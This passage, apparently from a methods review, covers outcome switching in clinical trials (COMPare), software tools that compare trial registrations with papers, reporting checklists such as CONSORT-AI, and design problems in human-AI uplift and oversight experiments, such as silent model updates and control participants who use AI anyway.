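One undeclared minor outcome was enough to earn a letter, so the figure of 58 out of 67 does not mean that 87% of the trials reached a doubtful conclusion. It is more worrying that 13 trials (19%) left out at least one planned primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether any particular switch had misled readers, and their counts cannot show whether any did.

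Some of the totals also depend on a counting rule. COMPare treated each time point as a separate outcome, so it counted 21 undeclared outcomes in one *BMJ* trial that measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years. The trial team complained that this exaggerated the problem. They have a point about the total, but the rule is reasonable. A treatment may look better at one time point than at another, and a team that can choose the time point afterwards has the same freedom as one that can choose the outcome.

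### The editors' arguments

NEJM rejected every letter. A deputy editor wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", and said in a later email that the journal lacked the space to report every secondary outcome. In a blog post that reprints the correspondence, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues reply that NEJM had space for 65 unplanned outcomes in the trials they checked, only two of which the authors had declared as new.

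The same editor argued that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and the protocol. COMPare did this, but few doctors will spend several hours checking a paper before they rely on it.

The editors of *Annals* objected more fundamentally, writing that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones and that although prespecification matters, "it is not an altar at which to worship". COMPare accepted changes to poor outcomes and asked only that authors declare them. In the *Annals* trials, authors had declared just 6% of the outcomes they added.

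*Annals* also complained that registry entries are often vague or outdated, which is why its editors preferred to check papers against protocols. Vagueness is a problem; in the median study in the 2015 review, 15% of registry entries left the primary outcome undefined or unclear. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol dated from before the trial began, so nobody outside the journal could repeat the editors' check. One *Annals* article stated that its protocol was available on request. When COMPare asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that the protocol was confidential, and the journal had to correct the statement.

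Editors at both NEJM and *Annals* also maintained that the discrepancies did not change what the trials meant. This argument is harder to dismiss, as one of COMPare's own favourite examples shows. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response*, Drysdale pointed to ASTRAL-1, a trial of a hepatitis C treatment. The registry listed stopping treatment because of side effects as a primary outcome, but the article presented it as a secondary one. Only one of 624 treated patients had stopped for that reason, so the switch hid nothing alarming. COMPare replied that tolerating harmless switches helps people get away with harmful ones. That is a good reason to enforce the rule everywhere, but it doesn't make every breach a serious error.

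In the comments under the same interview, an experienced trialist asked whether Alexander Fleming should have kept quiet about penicillin because he had not prespecified it. Another reader replied with an example from genetics. Testing one suspected gene against a cancer gives a meaningful p-value, but testing 5,000 genes produces about 250 false positives, so a scientist who reports a hit has to say how many genes were tested. Fleming could still have reported his discovery under that rule.

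COMPare's own assessments held up fairly well when challenged. NEJM gave journalists a list of six errors it said COMPare had made in assessing ASTRAL-1. Goldacre and colleagues reject all six, and in one case the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it. The team admits to two coding mistakes among 756 discrepancies. Trial authors and journal editors had a strong motive to find more, so the low number is more convincing than it would be from an internal check.

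A companion article by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), also titled *COMPare*, covers trial authors' replies. Twenty trial teams answered the 23 published letters, and nearly all of them made statements that the COMPare team considered wrong or problematic. That judgment is less independent than the COMPare team's counts of outcomes, which anyone can check, because the team was assessing replies to its own criticism.

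The letters led to only one formal correction of a misreported outcome, a 149-word notice in the *BMJ*. *The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to submit letters, then took an average of 150 days to publish those it accepted. *Annals* began requiring authors to publish their protocols. Lewis, in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols*, presents this change as following COMPare's findings, although the journal told reporters that it had planned the move earlier. Under CONSORT 2025, authors should now state where readers can find both the protocol and the statistical analysis plan.

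Giving reviewers the registration may not be enough either. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, a 2023 review by the TARG Meta-Research Group, covers 89 articles on the subject, of which only COMPare's tried to correct the papers it criticized. The review also mentions a later trial in which sending peer reviewers information about each study's registration did not reduce discrepancies.

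### Software that compares plans with papers

If the main obstacle is hours of dull reading, language models could do much of that reading. RegCheck, a free tool from Cummins and colleagues, compares a paper with its registration. The user supplies both documents and chooses what to compare, such as sample size or primary outcome. The software cuts the documents into short passages and uses a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to find the ones relevant to each item. A language model then reads only those passages and returns a verdict of deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. Each verdict links to the quotations behind it, so the user can check it in seconds.

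Cummins and colleagues illustrate RegCheck with an invented diabetes trial. The registration names the change in average blood sugar over 24 weeks as the primary outcome, while the paper reports the proportion of patients who fell below a target level. The tool flags this as a deviation. It also flags a change in the kidney-function cut-off for excluding patients, from 30 to 45, which a tired reviewer could easily overlook. It returns "insufficient evidence" for a planned measure of body weight that it cannot find in the paper, since the result may be in a supplement that nobody uploaded.

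Cummins and colleagues argue against the simpler approach of uploading both files to an ordinary chatbot, because the answer then depends on the user's wording and on settings the provider can change without notice. A chatbot that compares everything in one reply may also let an early mistake influence its later judgements, so RegCheck checks each item separately. Because unpublished manuscripts are confidential, RegCheck can also run entirely on a user's own computer, which would matter for a trial on biological weapons.

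RegCheck's accuracy is still unknown. As of July 2026, its developers had only results from their own informal testing, in which it seemed "generally very accurate" and caught deviations that team members had missed. They warn that it can miss real deviations and flag false ones. Formal testing is under way. Experts disagree about what counts as a deviation, so the developers aim to show that RegCheck agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another.

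Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, used OpenAI models to compare the original ClinicalTrials.gov entries of 150 trials with the latest versions, which contain the results. The software identified 96% of the removed outcomes, 98% of the added ones, and every change of rank. Among outcomes present in both versions, it caught 97% of those whose definition or completeness had changed, and 95% of the changes it flagged were real. With GPT-4o, each comparison took 96 seconds and cost $0.30.

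These figures are impressive for models that are now well behind the best available. But accuracy could be lower on journal articles, because a registry entry has a labelled field for each outcome, whereas an article may spread the same information across its methods section, tables and an appendix. Ying and colleagues also found that only 13% of the outcomes in the original entries were completely defined, and while software can flag a vague entry, it cannot recover what the researchers intended.

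*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well smaller open models, which a cautious team could run privately, judge whether planned and reported outcomes match. The best single model had an F1 score of 0.75, and a majority vote of three reached 0.78. F1 combines the share of true cases that a system finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and 1 is perfect. Ying's system has an F1 score of about 0.96 for detecting changes. The datasets and tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much performance a team loses by using a small model, but 0.78 is too low to replace a human reader.

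For now, these tools are best used to point reviewers to suspicious passages. Authors could also run them before submission, which would catch honest mistakes with almost no effort.

### One laboratory trial and its possible headlines

The trial of 153 novices in a Cambridge laboratory shows how much an undisclosed switch could change. Before participants began, Hong and colleagues had registered completion of all three core tasks as the primary outcome, but the same data could have supported quite different headlines:

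| Possible headline | Result behind it | What the result actually was |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots make no clear difference to novices in the lab | 5.2% against 6.6%, p = 0.759 | The registered primary outcome |
| Chatbots help novices grow human cells | 79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025 | A secondary outcome, among regular attenders only |
| Chatbots save novices six days | Cells grown about six days sooner, p = 0.02 | A planned exploratory analysis |
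| Chatbots raise novices' success by 40% | Ratio of about 1.4, plausible range 0.74 to 2.62 | A model built after the fact |

If the team had switched outcomes without disclosing it, the paper could have opened with the second headline. Readers would have seen a significant result from a randomized, blinded trial without knowing that the team had planned to judge AI by a different measure or that the p-value among all participants was 0.059.

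The table of main results gives twelve p-values, one for the primary outcome and one for each of five tasks, calculated both for everyone and for the regular attenders. Only one of the twelve is below 0.05. If the treatment had no effect, twelve independent tests would produce at least one such result 46% of the time. These tests overlap heavily, so the real figure is lower, but one such result in twelve is weak evidence. The faster progress makes an effect on cell growing somewhat more plausible, but it is not independent confirmation because it comes from the same people doing the same task.

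Hong and colleagues had also preregistered that they would test only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would double the p-value among regular attenders to about 0.05.

The pooled estimate of 1.4 combines results across tasks because too few people finished the harder ones for any single comparison to be informative. The model uses data from the other tasks to inform the estimate for each task, and it accounts for differences in skill between people. The 1.4 is the predicted effect on a new task of the same general kind, with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. For the three core tasks alone, the estimate is 1.32.

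The team tried four versions of this model and chose between them by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to, not by the size of the AI effect. All four gave broadly similar pooled estimates. These are good safeguards for an unplanned analysis, but they don't remove the main difficulty, which is that the team decided to pool the tasks because the planned analyses had been uninformative. The range also includes both a modest hindrance and more than a doubling.

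### A plan that arrived late

Hong and colleagues were not the first to rely on an analysis plan filed after the start but before unblinding. The PATHWAY-2 investigators, who tested drugs for treatment-resistant high blood pressure, defended their outcomes to COMPare on the same grounds. COMPare replied that plans count from the start of a trial, and that researchers must declare any later changes. Blinding stops researchers from choosing whatever favours one arm, while declaring changes lets readers see that the researchers made a choice.

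The Cambridge team declared its changes. The first registration had specified a z-test, a standard comparison of two percentages that becomes unreliable when successes are rare. The later plan replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which remains reliable with small numbers. This was clearly the right choice for the primary outcome, which had nine successes in total.

The reason for the change is less compelling for cell growing, where 95 people succeeded. Using the published counts for all 153 participants, the basic z-test gives a p-value of about 0.042, which would count as significant. Fisher's test gives 0.059, as does a z-test with a common adjustment for small samples. A disclosed and defensible change of test therefore turned one secondary result from significant to non-significant, which makes AI look less helpful. Using one test for every outcome is reasonable, and a blinded team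 could not have known which direction the change would favor. But the same change would have looked very suspicious if an AI company had made it after seeing the results.

Blinding also doesn't hide all information about the results. Hong and colleagues' reason for changing the test implies that they already knew how few people were succeeding overall. A team can't tell from such totals which arm is ahead, but it can tell that a hard primary outcome probably won't show a difference between arms. Hong and colleagues kept their primary outcome, but a less scrupulous team could have switched to an easier one.

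The evidence for the blinding is the team's own account of its procedures. The two arms worked in separate spaces, so staff who watched participants could have guessed who had AI. To stop staff from linking those guesses to results, participants submitted samples under a secret code and used a nickname, such as "Wise Wolf", for everything else. A registration date cannot prove that this worked. The article also does not state which of the two documents first set the cut-off of 35 sessions for regular attenders, and the p-value of 0.025 depends on that cut-off. Both documents are public, so readers can check this, which most uplift studies do not allow.

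### OpenAI's 2024 study

A similar problem had caused a public argument two years earlier. In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students who worked on written tasks about the stages of creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score, on a ten-point scale, by 0.88 among experts and 0.25 among students. The researchers also measured several other outcomes, including completeness and speed, and reported no statistically significant effect after correcting for the number of comparisons.

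The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, objected to the correction. He argued that the experts' improvement in accuracy would have counted as significant without it, and that a safety study should not have explained away a warning sign.

The simplest such correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each result must reach 0.005 instead of 0.05, which lowers the chance of any false positive from 40% to about 5%. The stricter threshold also makes a study more likely to miss a real effect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a given effect at the 0.05 threshold has only about a 50% chance at 0.005. This caution protects patients from useless treatments in a drug trial, but in a study of whether a model helps people make weapons, it can benefit the developer by making a real risk harder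 to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues would limit corrections of this kind for that reason.

Marcus was right about that drawback, but dropping the correction after seeing which result would benefit also lets researchers choose the answer. Whether to correct depends on what the study was designed to test. The p-value for accuracy needs no adjustment if accuracy was the only question, but it does if accuracy was one of many measures, any of which might have raised concern. A public record made before the study, naming a single primary outcome, would have left much less to argue about.

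Hong and colleagues did name one, and they made no correction across their secondary outcomes because each task reflected a separate laboratory skill. Dividing the significance threshold among the four secondary tasks would have lowered it to 0.0125, and the cell-growing result would not have met it even among regular attenders. A regulator who fears missing a danger may still want to follow up that result. From the registered plan and the full set of p-values, the regulator can see how many tests could have produced such a result.

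## Reporting checklists for trials of AI

Readers can compare a study's plan with its paper only if the paper describes the study fully, and many papers do not. Reporting guidelines list what the description must contain. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) begins by quoting the statistician Douglas Altman on the aim: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done." The statement is the latest version of a checklist that first appeared in 1996.

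A reporting checklist helps readers see how a study was done, but a study can meet every item and still be unsound. Suppose a team tests an oversight method on 30 colleagues, tells them what result it hopes for, and loses half the participants in one arm before the trial ends. Readers can see that the trial is poor if the report states these facts, but may otherwise mistake it for a good one.

### How the AI extensions were made

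CONSORT and SPIRIT were written with drugs and operations in mind. Trials of AI systems raise further questions, such as which version the doctors used and what happened when a scan was too blurred for the software to read. In 2020 a group based mainly at the University of Birmingham published two sets of extra items, CONSORT-AI for trial reports and SPIRIT-AI for protocols. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) describe how the group developed them in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*.

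The group first searched for existing trials, and in May 2019 it found 316 on ClinicalTrials.gov, of which 62 had finished and only seven had published results. It drew up 29 candidate items from those seven trials, an earlier review of diagnostic AI, and conversations with experts.

It then ran a Delphi survey, which collects a group's opinions over several rounds. The organizers invited 169 experts, including doctors, statisticians, computer scientists, journal editors, regulators and patients. In the first round, 103 of them rated each item from 1 to 9 for importance, and 91 returned for the second. Respondents proposed 12 more items.

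In January 2020, 31 of the participants met for two days to discuss all 41 items and vote on them anonymously. An item needed 80% support to pass. One item about poor-quality input data received 77%, then 97% after the group reworded it. Another 34 people tested the draft's wording. The final lists had 14 items for reports and 15 for protocols.

This is a careful way to collect expert judgement, but the experts had very little evidence to work with. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions had no completed trials to support them, and that most medical AI at the time detected disease, made diagnoses or sorted patients by urgency. The group also excluded systems that keep learning during use because it knew of no real examples in healthcare.

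### What the added items cover

Three of the CONSORT-AI items concern intended use. The title or abstract should state that the trial involves AI, what type of model it is and what it is for. The introduction should explain who would use it and at what point in a patient's care. The same software might replace a doctor's judgement, add to it or settle a disagreement between two doctors, and a trial of one use reveals little about the others.

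Authors also state which version of the algorithm they used, whether earlier studies tested that version, and whether it changed during the trial. They describe how they set up the system at each site, including any special hardware or retraining on local data.

Four items separate the people in a trial from the data the AI receives, because an eligible patient may have a scan that is too poor for the software. Authors report the entry criteria for participants, the entry criteria for input data, how they obtained and selected the data, and how they handled bad or missing data. If they dropped blurred scans without saying so, the system would appear to perform better than it would in an ordinary clinic.

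Another item covers the skill required of users. In some trials a specialist chooses which part of a tissue slide the AI will examine, so the result depends partly on that person. Without a description of the training and instructions users received, readers cannot tell whether a mistake came from the software or from someone using it wrongly.

Authors then specify the system's output and how it contributed to the decision. Liu and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates the probability of skin cancer. The report should explain what doctors were meant to do with the estimate, such as removing the mole if the probability exceeded 80%, and whether they did so.

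Under the last two items, authors report any analysis of the AI's mistakes, or explain why they did none, and state whether others can obtain the system or its code.

The protocol items are nearly the same as those in CONSORT-AI, but written in the future tense. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds one item that CONSORT-AI lacks, a description of the existing evidence for the system. Researchers also state in advance how they will look for errors and whether they will release the code, according to *New reporting guidelines for trials in artificial intelligence published* (2020) from the EQUATOR Network, which keeps a library of reporting guidelines for health research.

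### Open science in the 2025 revisions

The 2025 versions of CONSORT and SPIRIT each have a new section on open science. Under CONSORT, researchers now report the date of registration as well as the registry and number, so readers can spot a late registration from the report itself. They also state where to find the protocol, analysis plan, anonymized participant data, and analysis code, and they disclose who funded the trial, the funder's role, and their own financial interests. Chan and colleagues included matching items in SPIRIT, along with a plan for telling participants and the public about the results.

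Other changes also matter for trials of AI. Authors now describe the treatment as participants actually received it, including how closely participants followed it. In a chatbot trial, that would mean reporting how much participants used the chatbot. Authors also explain how they looked for harms, whom they included in each analysis, and how they handled missing data.

The AI extensions have not been updated since 2020. Hopewell and colleagues plan to align the CONSORT extensions with the 2025 checklist and recommend using the existing versions until then, but their item numbers no longer match the main checklist. CONSORT-AI puts the algorithm version under item 5, which covered the treatment in the 2010 checklist but now covers funding and conflicts of interest. It puts error analysis under item 19, which covered harms in 2010 and is now part of randomization.

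A new extension for AI safety experiments may also be hard to get. The group that maintains CONSORT and SPIRIT wants fewer extensions, because having too many confuses authors, and it would rather people use the existing ones.

### How closely trials follow CONSORT-AI

Two audits give very different impressions. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 medical trials from the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared. Many tested software that highlights suspicious tissue during an endoscopy or improves a medical image. The median trial met 90% of all the checklist items and 86% of the 14 AI items.

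*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) covers a later generation of systems. It includes 74 reports published up to April 2026, all but one of which concerned a language model. Together, the reports fully met only about 49% of the applicable AI items.

| What authors should report | Martindale and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
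| Intended use, in the title or abstract | 100% | 99% |
| Algorithm version | 20% | 23% |
| Which input data were eligible | 74% | 4% |
| How they obtained and selected input data | 97% | 12% |
| How they handled poor or missing input | 63% | 0% |
| Users' part in handling input, and the skill required | 97% | 34% |
| How the output entered decisions | 100% | 51% |
| Analysis of errors | 77% | 36% |
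| Access to the system or code | 42% | 42% |

Much of the gap comes from differences in scoring. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply to the trial. They also worked with the developers of CONSORT-AI, who understood the items well but had an interest in how the checklist performed. Ko and colleagues excluded items that did not apply. They turned each requirement in the guideline's explanatory text into a question and gave an item credit only if the report answered all of its questions. With partial credit, the scores rose from 34% to 69% for user skill and from 12% to 46% for obtaining and selecting input. Comparing the two audits therefore cannot show that reporting got worse.

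They do agree that authors often omit version and access, under either scoring rule. Ko and colleagues also cite an audit of primary care trials, in which authors adequately reported 65% of applicable items, and an audit of ophthalmology trials that found no reported cases of performance errors.

Some of the information is missing because the checklist suits the technology poorly. Researchers can define a bad scan in advance, for instance by its resolution, and have software reject it, but participants in a chatbot trial write the input as they go along. Ko and colleagues gave no credit for the item on obtaining and selecting input when participants could type whatever they liked. That seems harsh, because "participants typed freely" accurately describes how the AI got its input. Their suggested revision is more sensible. Authors would say whether people typed freely, filled in a template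 or went through a trained intermediary, and what filtering happened before the text reached the model.

CONSORT-AI also has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Only 20 of the 74 reports included it. The checklist doesn't cover settings such as temperature either, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Ko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o diagnosed four emergency cases many times. When the cases included physical examination results, the leading diagnosis was right 100% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 89.4% at a temperature of 1. A paper could therefore state the exact model version without giving readers enough information to repeat the trial.

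The largest difference in the audit was between trials for professionals and trials for the public. All 23 reports on systems for clinicians explained how the output contributed to decisions, compared with six of the 38 on systems for patients or other laypeople. What users were told about interpreting the answers matters more in trials with laypeople, because they are the least able to spot a mistake. Researchers may leave this out because they assume that a member of the public simply reads the answer.

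### Whether checklists improve reporting

The best evidence for checklists comes from a review by Cochrane, an organization that synthesizes medical research. According to Hopewell and colleagues, the review combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Authors reported 25 of 27 CONSORT items more completely in journals that endorsed the checklist than in journals that did not. Hopewell and colleagues accept that this cannot prove endorsement caused the more complete reporting, since journals that endorse CONSORT may have stricter editors or attract better trialists.

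Results from Martindale's team support this doubt. Trials in journals that required the general CONSORT 2010 checklist met a median of 86% of the AI items, compared with 79% in journals that required no guideline. CONSORT 2010 has no AI items, so something else about those journals probably explains at least part of the difference. Martindale's team suggests closer editorial scrutiny as an explanation.

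Of the 52 journals that published the trials in Martindale's audit, only two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, while 28 required CONSORT 2010. Both trials published in the journals that required CONSORT-AI met every item, but two trials are too few to show that requiring the checklist improves reporting.

In Ko's audit, the nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI fully met 64% of applicable items, compared with 47% for the rest. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two items, user skill and access, still showed a difference. Reports that cited the checklist did not detectably differ from the rest in whether they stated the version, but nine reports are too few to reveal a modest difference. Neither audit found that reporting improved over time.

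The evidence is therefore consistent with checklists helping a little, mainly where an editor insists on them. The COMPare results suggest that endorsing a checklist has little effect unless the journal enforces it.

### The 14 items in an oversight experiment

In the imagined experiment on showing people the evidence behind an AI system's answers, the team could use CONSORT 2025 with few changes to report the randomization, the sample and the statistics, but the AI items need more work.

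| CONSORT-AI item | Fit | What the team might report |
|---|---|---|
| AI and type of model | Direct | A chatbot built on a large language model |
| Intended use, in title or abstract | Direct | Helping people check factual answers |
| Purpose and users in patient care | Reword | Who would check answers outside the study, and what they could block |
| Eligibility of participants | Direct | Adults fluent in English |
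| Eligibility of input data | Reword | How the team chose the questions and the 20 planted errors |
| Integration into each site | Assumes a hospital | Screen layout, time limit, access to web search |
| Algorithm version | Assumes a fixed product and a regulator | Exact model, dates, system prompt and settings |
| Obtaining and selecting input | Reword | Whether the AI answered live or the team recorded its answers |
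| Poor or missing input | Reword | What people saw when the model refused or returned nothing |
| User skill | Direct | Subject knowledge, experience with AI, training received |
| Output | Direct | An answer, with or without quoted evidence |
| How output entered decisions | Reword | Errors accepted and correct answers rejected, in each arm |
| Analysis of errors | Reword | Which planted errors people missed, and any unplanned ones |
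| Access to system or code | Assumes a fixed product | How to obtain the model, and a saved copy of its answers |

The item on input data matters more here than it did in medicine. If the team plants 20 errors among 40 answers, a participant who distrusts everything will catch many of them. A person supervising a real system might see one error in several hundred answers, and would have far more opportunity to stop paying attention. Readers need to know the error rate and how the team chose the errors to judge whether the result applies outside the study.

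The decision item has a different role in an oversight experiment because the person's decision is the outcome, whereas a doctor's decision in a hospital trial is a step toward the patient's health. For each arm, the report should give both how many errors people flagged and how many correct answers they rejected. If people who see the evidence flag more errors but also reject more correct answers, they may only have become more suspicious.

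Error analysis is tricky when the team planted the errors, because the AI may also make a mistake that nobody on the team noticed. A participant who flags that mistake would be marked wrong. The report should explain how the team established the right answers and whether it rechecked any that participants unexpectedly rejected.

Small differences in the output can also matter. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, how much people relied on the assistant depended on which parts of its answer they saw. A report that says only "the AI gave advice" would be too vague to distinguish those conditions. Screenshots of each version would show the differences better than a paragraph of description.

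As part of the version item, Liu and colleagues ask authors to give a regulatory identifier where one exists, since an updated medical device gets a new one. This identifier has no equivalent outside medicine, so a chatbot used in a safety experiment doesn't have one. A commercial developer may also change or withdraw the chatbot at any time.

### Guidelines written for AI experiments

Kelly and colleagues' 33 guidelines are the closest thing to a standard for AI trials outside medicine. The team wrote them through a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, drawing on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. The guidelines fall under five principles. Four come from a well-known framework on validity: whether a study measures what it claims to, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, and whether the statistics support it. The fifth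 is whether others can check the work.

Unlike CONSORT, the guidelines set standards of quality. Kelly and colleagues tell researchers how to choose a sample size. They call for a single primary outcome, screens that are identical in both arms except for the AI, logs of how much people used the tool, and graders who do not know which arm produced the work. They also ask researchers to look for harms such as lost skills and over-reliance in both arms, and to disclose any help from the company whose product they are testing, including free access to its models.

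Their most demanding rule is a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. They argue that early studies set precedents in a young field, and that the stricter threshold cuts the rate of false positives from 5% to 0.5%. A looser threshold may be acceptable for a direct replication, or for a preregistered study with more than 1,000 people in each group. They also want researchers to describe evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of "significant" or "non-significant".

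The stricter threshold of 0.005 requires larger samples. Kelly and colleagues advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate exists. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, a simple comparison of two averages needs about 175 people per arm at the usual threshold of 0.05 and about 300 at 0.005. The 95% chance of detection that Vaccaro and colleagues want for safety studies raises the number at 0.005 to about 440. The imagined oversight experiment, with 400 people in all, would be too small at 0.005 for either chance of detection.

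Online studies can usually recruit the extra people, but a laboratory trial like the one in Cambridge probably cannot. The finding by Carro and colleagues that debate helps human judges (p = 0.028) would not meet the threshold. "Suggestive" fairly describes a single result like that, so the graded labels may be more useful than the threshold.

The guidelines fit uplift trials better than oversight experiments. Kelly and colleagues have in mind trials that compare people with and without AI, and much of their advice is about keeping AI away from the control group. In the imagined experiment, however, both arms use the same AI and differ only in what it shows them. Kelly and colleagues also say that earlier frameworks largely omit the reporting of human-AI interaction. This understates CONSORT-AI's coverage, which includes items on users' training and on how they acted on the output.

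Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has not been through a systematic community review or a pilot, and that no study has examined whether following it improves research. They also admit that smaller teams may struggle with the cost. For now, the 33 guidelines are best used as a planning aid rather than a requirement imposed by journals or regulators, because they are untested.

A different checklist covers human baselines, the scores that people achieve on the same test as an AI model. Claims that a model is "superhuman" depend on these baselines. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) published the checklist in *Position*, a paper at a leading machine learning conference, and applied it to 115 baselines. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. A baseline study usually has no treatment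 to randomize, so most of CONSORT does not apply, but readers still need to know who the people were and whether they took the same test as the model under the same conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for company reports on chemical and biological risks, also has items on human baselines.

Researchers who publish oversight experiments at computer science conferences already fill in a checklist, but it covers little of this. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compares two such checklists with a list of 22 concerns about how researchers evaluate AI. The checklist for NeurIPS, where Carro's team published, addresses six, and the one for the ACL, the main conference on language processing, addresses eight. On human participants, both mainly request the instructions people received and what they were paid. Those details matter for ethics and for repeating the study,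 but they do not show how skilled the participants were.

Language processing research, which lacks a fuller checklist, has gaps in its reporting. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examines papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people judged longer texts written by AI. It finds that authors often leave out important details, even though its 20 basic criteria give credit for any information, however thin. It argues that authors can describe recruitment, instructions and agreement between judges briefly, despite the strict conference page limits usually given as the reason for omitting them. It proposes the 20 criteria as a minimum template.

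## Defining the AI system and the comparison group

In a drug trial, every tablet in the treatment arm contains the same compound at the same dose, and people in the control arm take a placebo, a dummy tablet that looks identical. Experiments on AI systems often have neither a fixed treatment nor a placebo. The company that runs the system can change it during the trial, participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and people in the control arm may have a similar chatbot on their phones. Under CONSORT-AI, trial reports should state the algorithm version, but this describes only part of the treatment and nothing about the control arm.

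Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about these problems in July and August 2025. The practitioners discussed 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants and ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. Fifteen were randomized trials, six mainly concerned biology, and seven examined whether AI could help an attacker. Some of these trials will stay unpublished, so the interviews are a rare source on what goes wrong in them. But only one practitioner worked for an AI company, so we can learn little from the interviews about how developers run their own trials.

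### What participants actually use

A chatbot consists of several layers of software. The model writes the text, following the system prompt. Safety filters block some requests and answers, and tools let the model search the web or run code. A usage limit may cut someone off partway through their work. The company can change any of these separately. Two people may also get very different results from the same system because only one has learned to use it.

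Suppose a team plans a six-week trial of whether a chatbot helps novices find security flaws in software. It could register the following details and keep a matching log:

| Element | Entry before the trial | Log during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version identifier, provider and settings | Identifier attached to each answer |
| System prompt | Full text | Any change, with its date |
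| Safety filters | Same filters as the public version, or which ones the team removed | Refusals per person |
| Tools | Web search on, code execution off | Tools used and failures |
| Usage limits | 200 messages per person per day | Days on which anyone hit the limit |
| User training | One-hour lesson and its materials | Attendance and score on a short skills test |
| Control group | Search engines allowed; chatbots and AI autocomplete banned | Network records and admitted breaches |

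The entry on safety filters is especially important in misuse studies. If the chatbot refuses most questions about attacks, a trial may find no benefit even though the underlying model could have helped a great deal. That result would be reassuring for the public product but not for a stolen copy without filters.

Some settings matter less than others. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 coding tasks through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and varied the software around the model. With a year-old release of Claude Code, the model scored within one task of its usual result, and only the cost changed. When the model had no access to the command line, its outcomes differed from those of normal runs in 4 of 135 comparisons, while normal runs differed from one another in 6 of 135. These tests had no human users, who might work quite differently with an older interface.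 Still, a team with limited time should probably worry more about the model and its instructions than about every software update.

### Models that change during the study

Paskov and colleagues rate silent updates as the only problem with little or no precedent in other randomized trials. While designing an experiment, one practitioner noticed that a model had started refusing more requests, though its name hadn't changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. The practitioner warned that a team unaware of such an update during a three-month study would be "comparing apples and oranges".

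If everyone gets a model update on the same day during the study, the comparison between arms can remain fair, but the result applies to a changing product instead of one model. If the company gives the update to some users first, people in the same arm receive different treatments at the same time, and differences between their outcomes may come from the model version.

A model can also become unavailable during a study. A US export-control directive cut off Claude Fable 5 for all customers from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and a team halfway through a randomized trial of it would have had to stop, wait or switch models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes who has access. It compared how often software projects accepted code from Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension, using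 developers who had never used the model as the control group. This design avoids asking anyone to give up AI for a study, but it assumes that acceptance rates in the two groups would have changed in the same way without the suspension.

The practitioners mainly propose that companies guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, or let researchers use a stored copy in a secure environment. Either arrangement makes an independent team depend on the company whose product it is testing. A frozen model also resembles the public product less over time. Teams can avoid the dependence by running a model with downloadable weights themselves, but the strongest models are rarely available that way.

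Without a guarantee that the model will stay the same during a trial, a team could send it the same test questions every morning and register in advance how large a change in the answers would count as a new version. This is cheap, but it can only catch changes that affect the answers to those questions. Shorter trials also reduce the risk that the model will change partway through, but they can't measure skills that take weeks to develop.

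### Control participants who use AI anyway

Control participants in a human-AI experiment can use a chatbot if they have a browser, whereas control patients in a drug trial usually can't obtain the drug. Paskov and colleagues call it contamination when control participants use AI, and spillover when participants with AI pass on what they have learned to the control group, as classmates or colleagues might. If AI helps, both tend to reduce the measured benefit.

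Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) shows how small the difference in AI use between the treatment and control groups can become. The company gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Among those offered the tool, 34% used AI for data cleaning and 42% for data analysis, compared with 25% and 35% of the control group. The group with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

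A trial like this measures the effect of offering a tool, which can be much smaller than the effect of using it. Suppose AI saves each user ten hours of data cleaning. An offer that raises use from 25% to 34% saves an average of only 0.9 hours per person. Researchers can recover the ten hours by dividing 0.9 by the nine-point difference in use, but only if the offer has no effect except through that use. When the difference in use is small, the resulting estimate is also very imprecise. A university buying subscriptions may want to know the effect of the offer, but a regulator asking what a model makes possible needs the effect of use.

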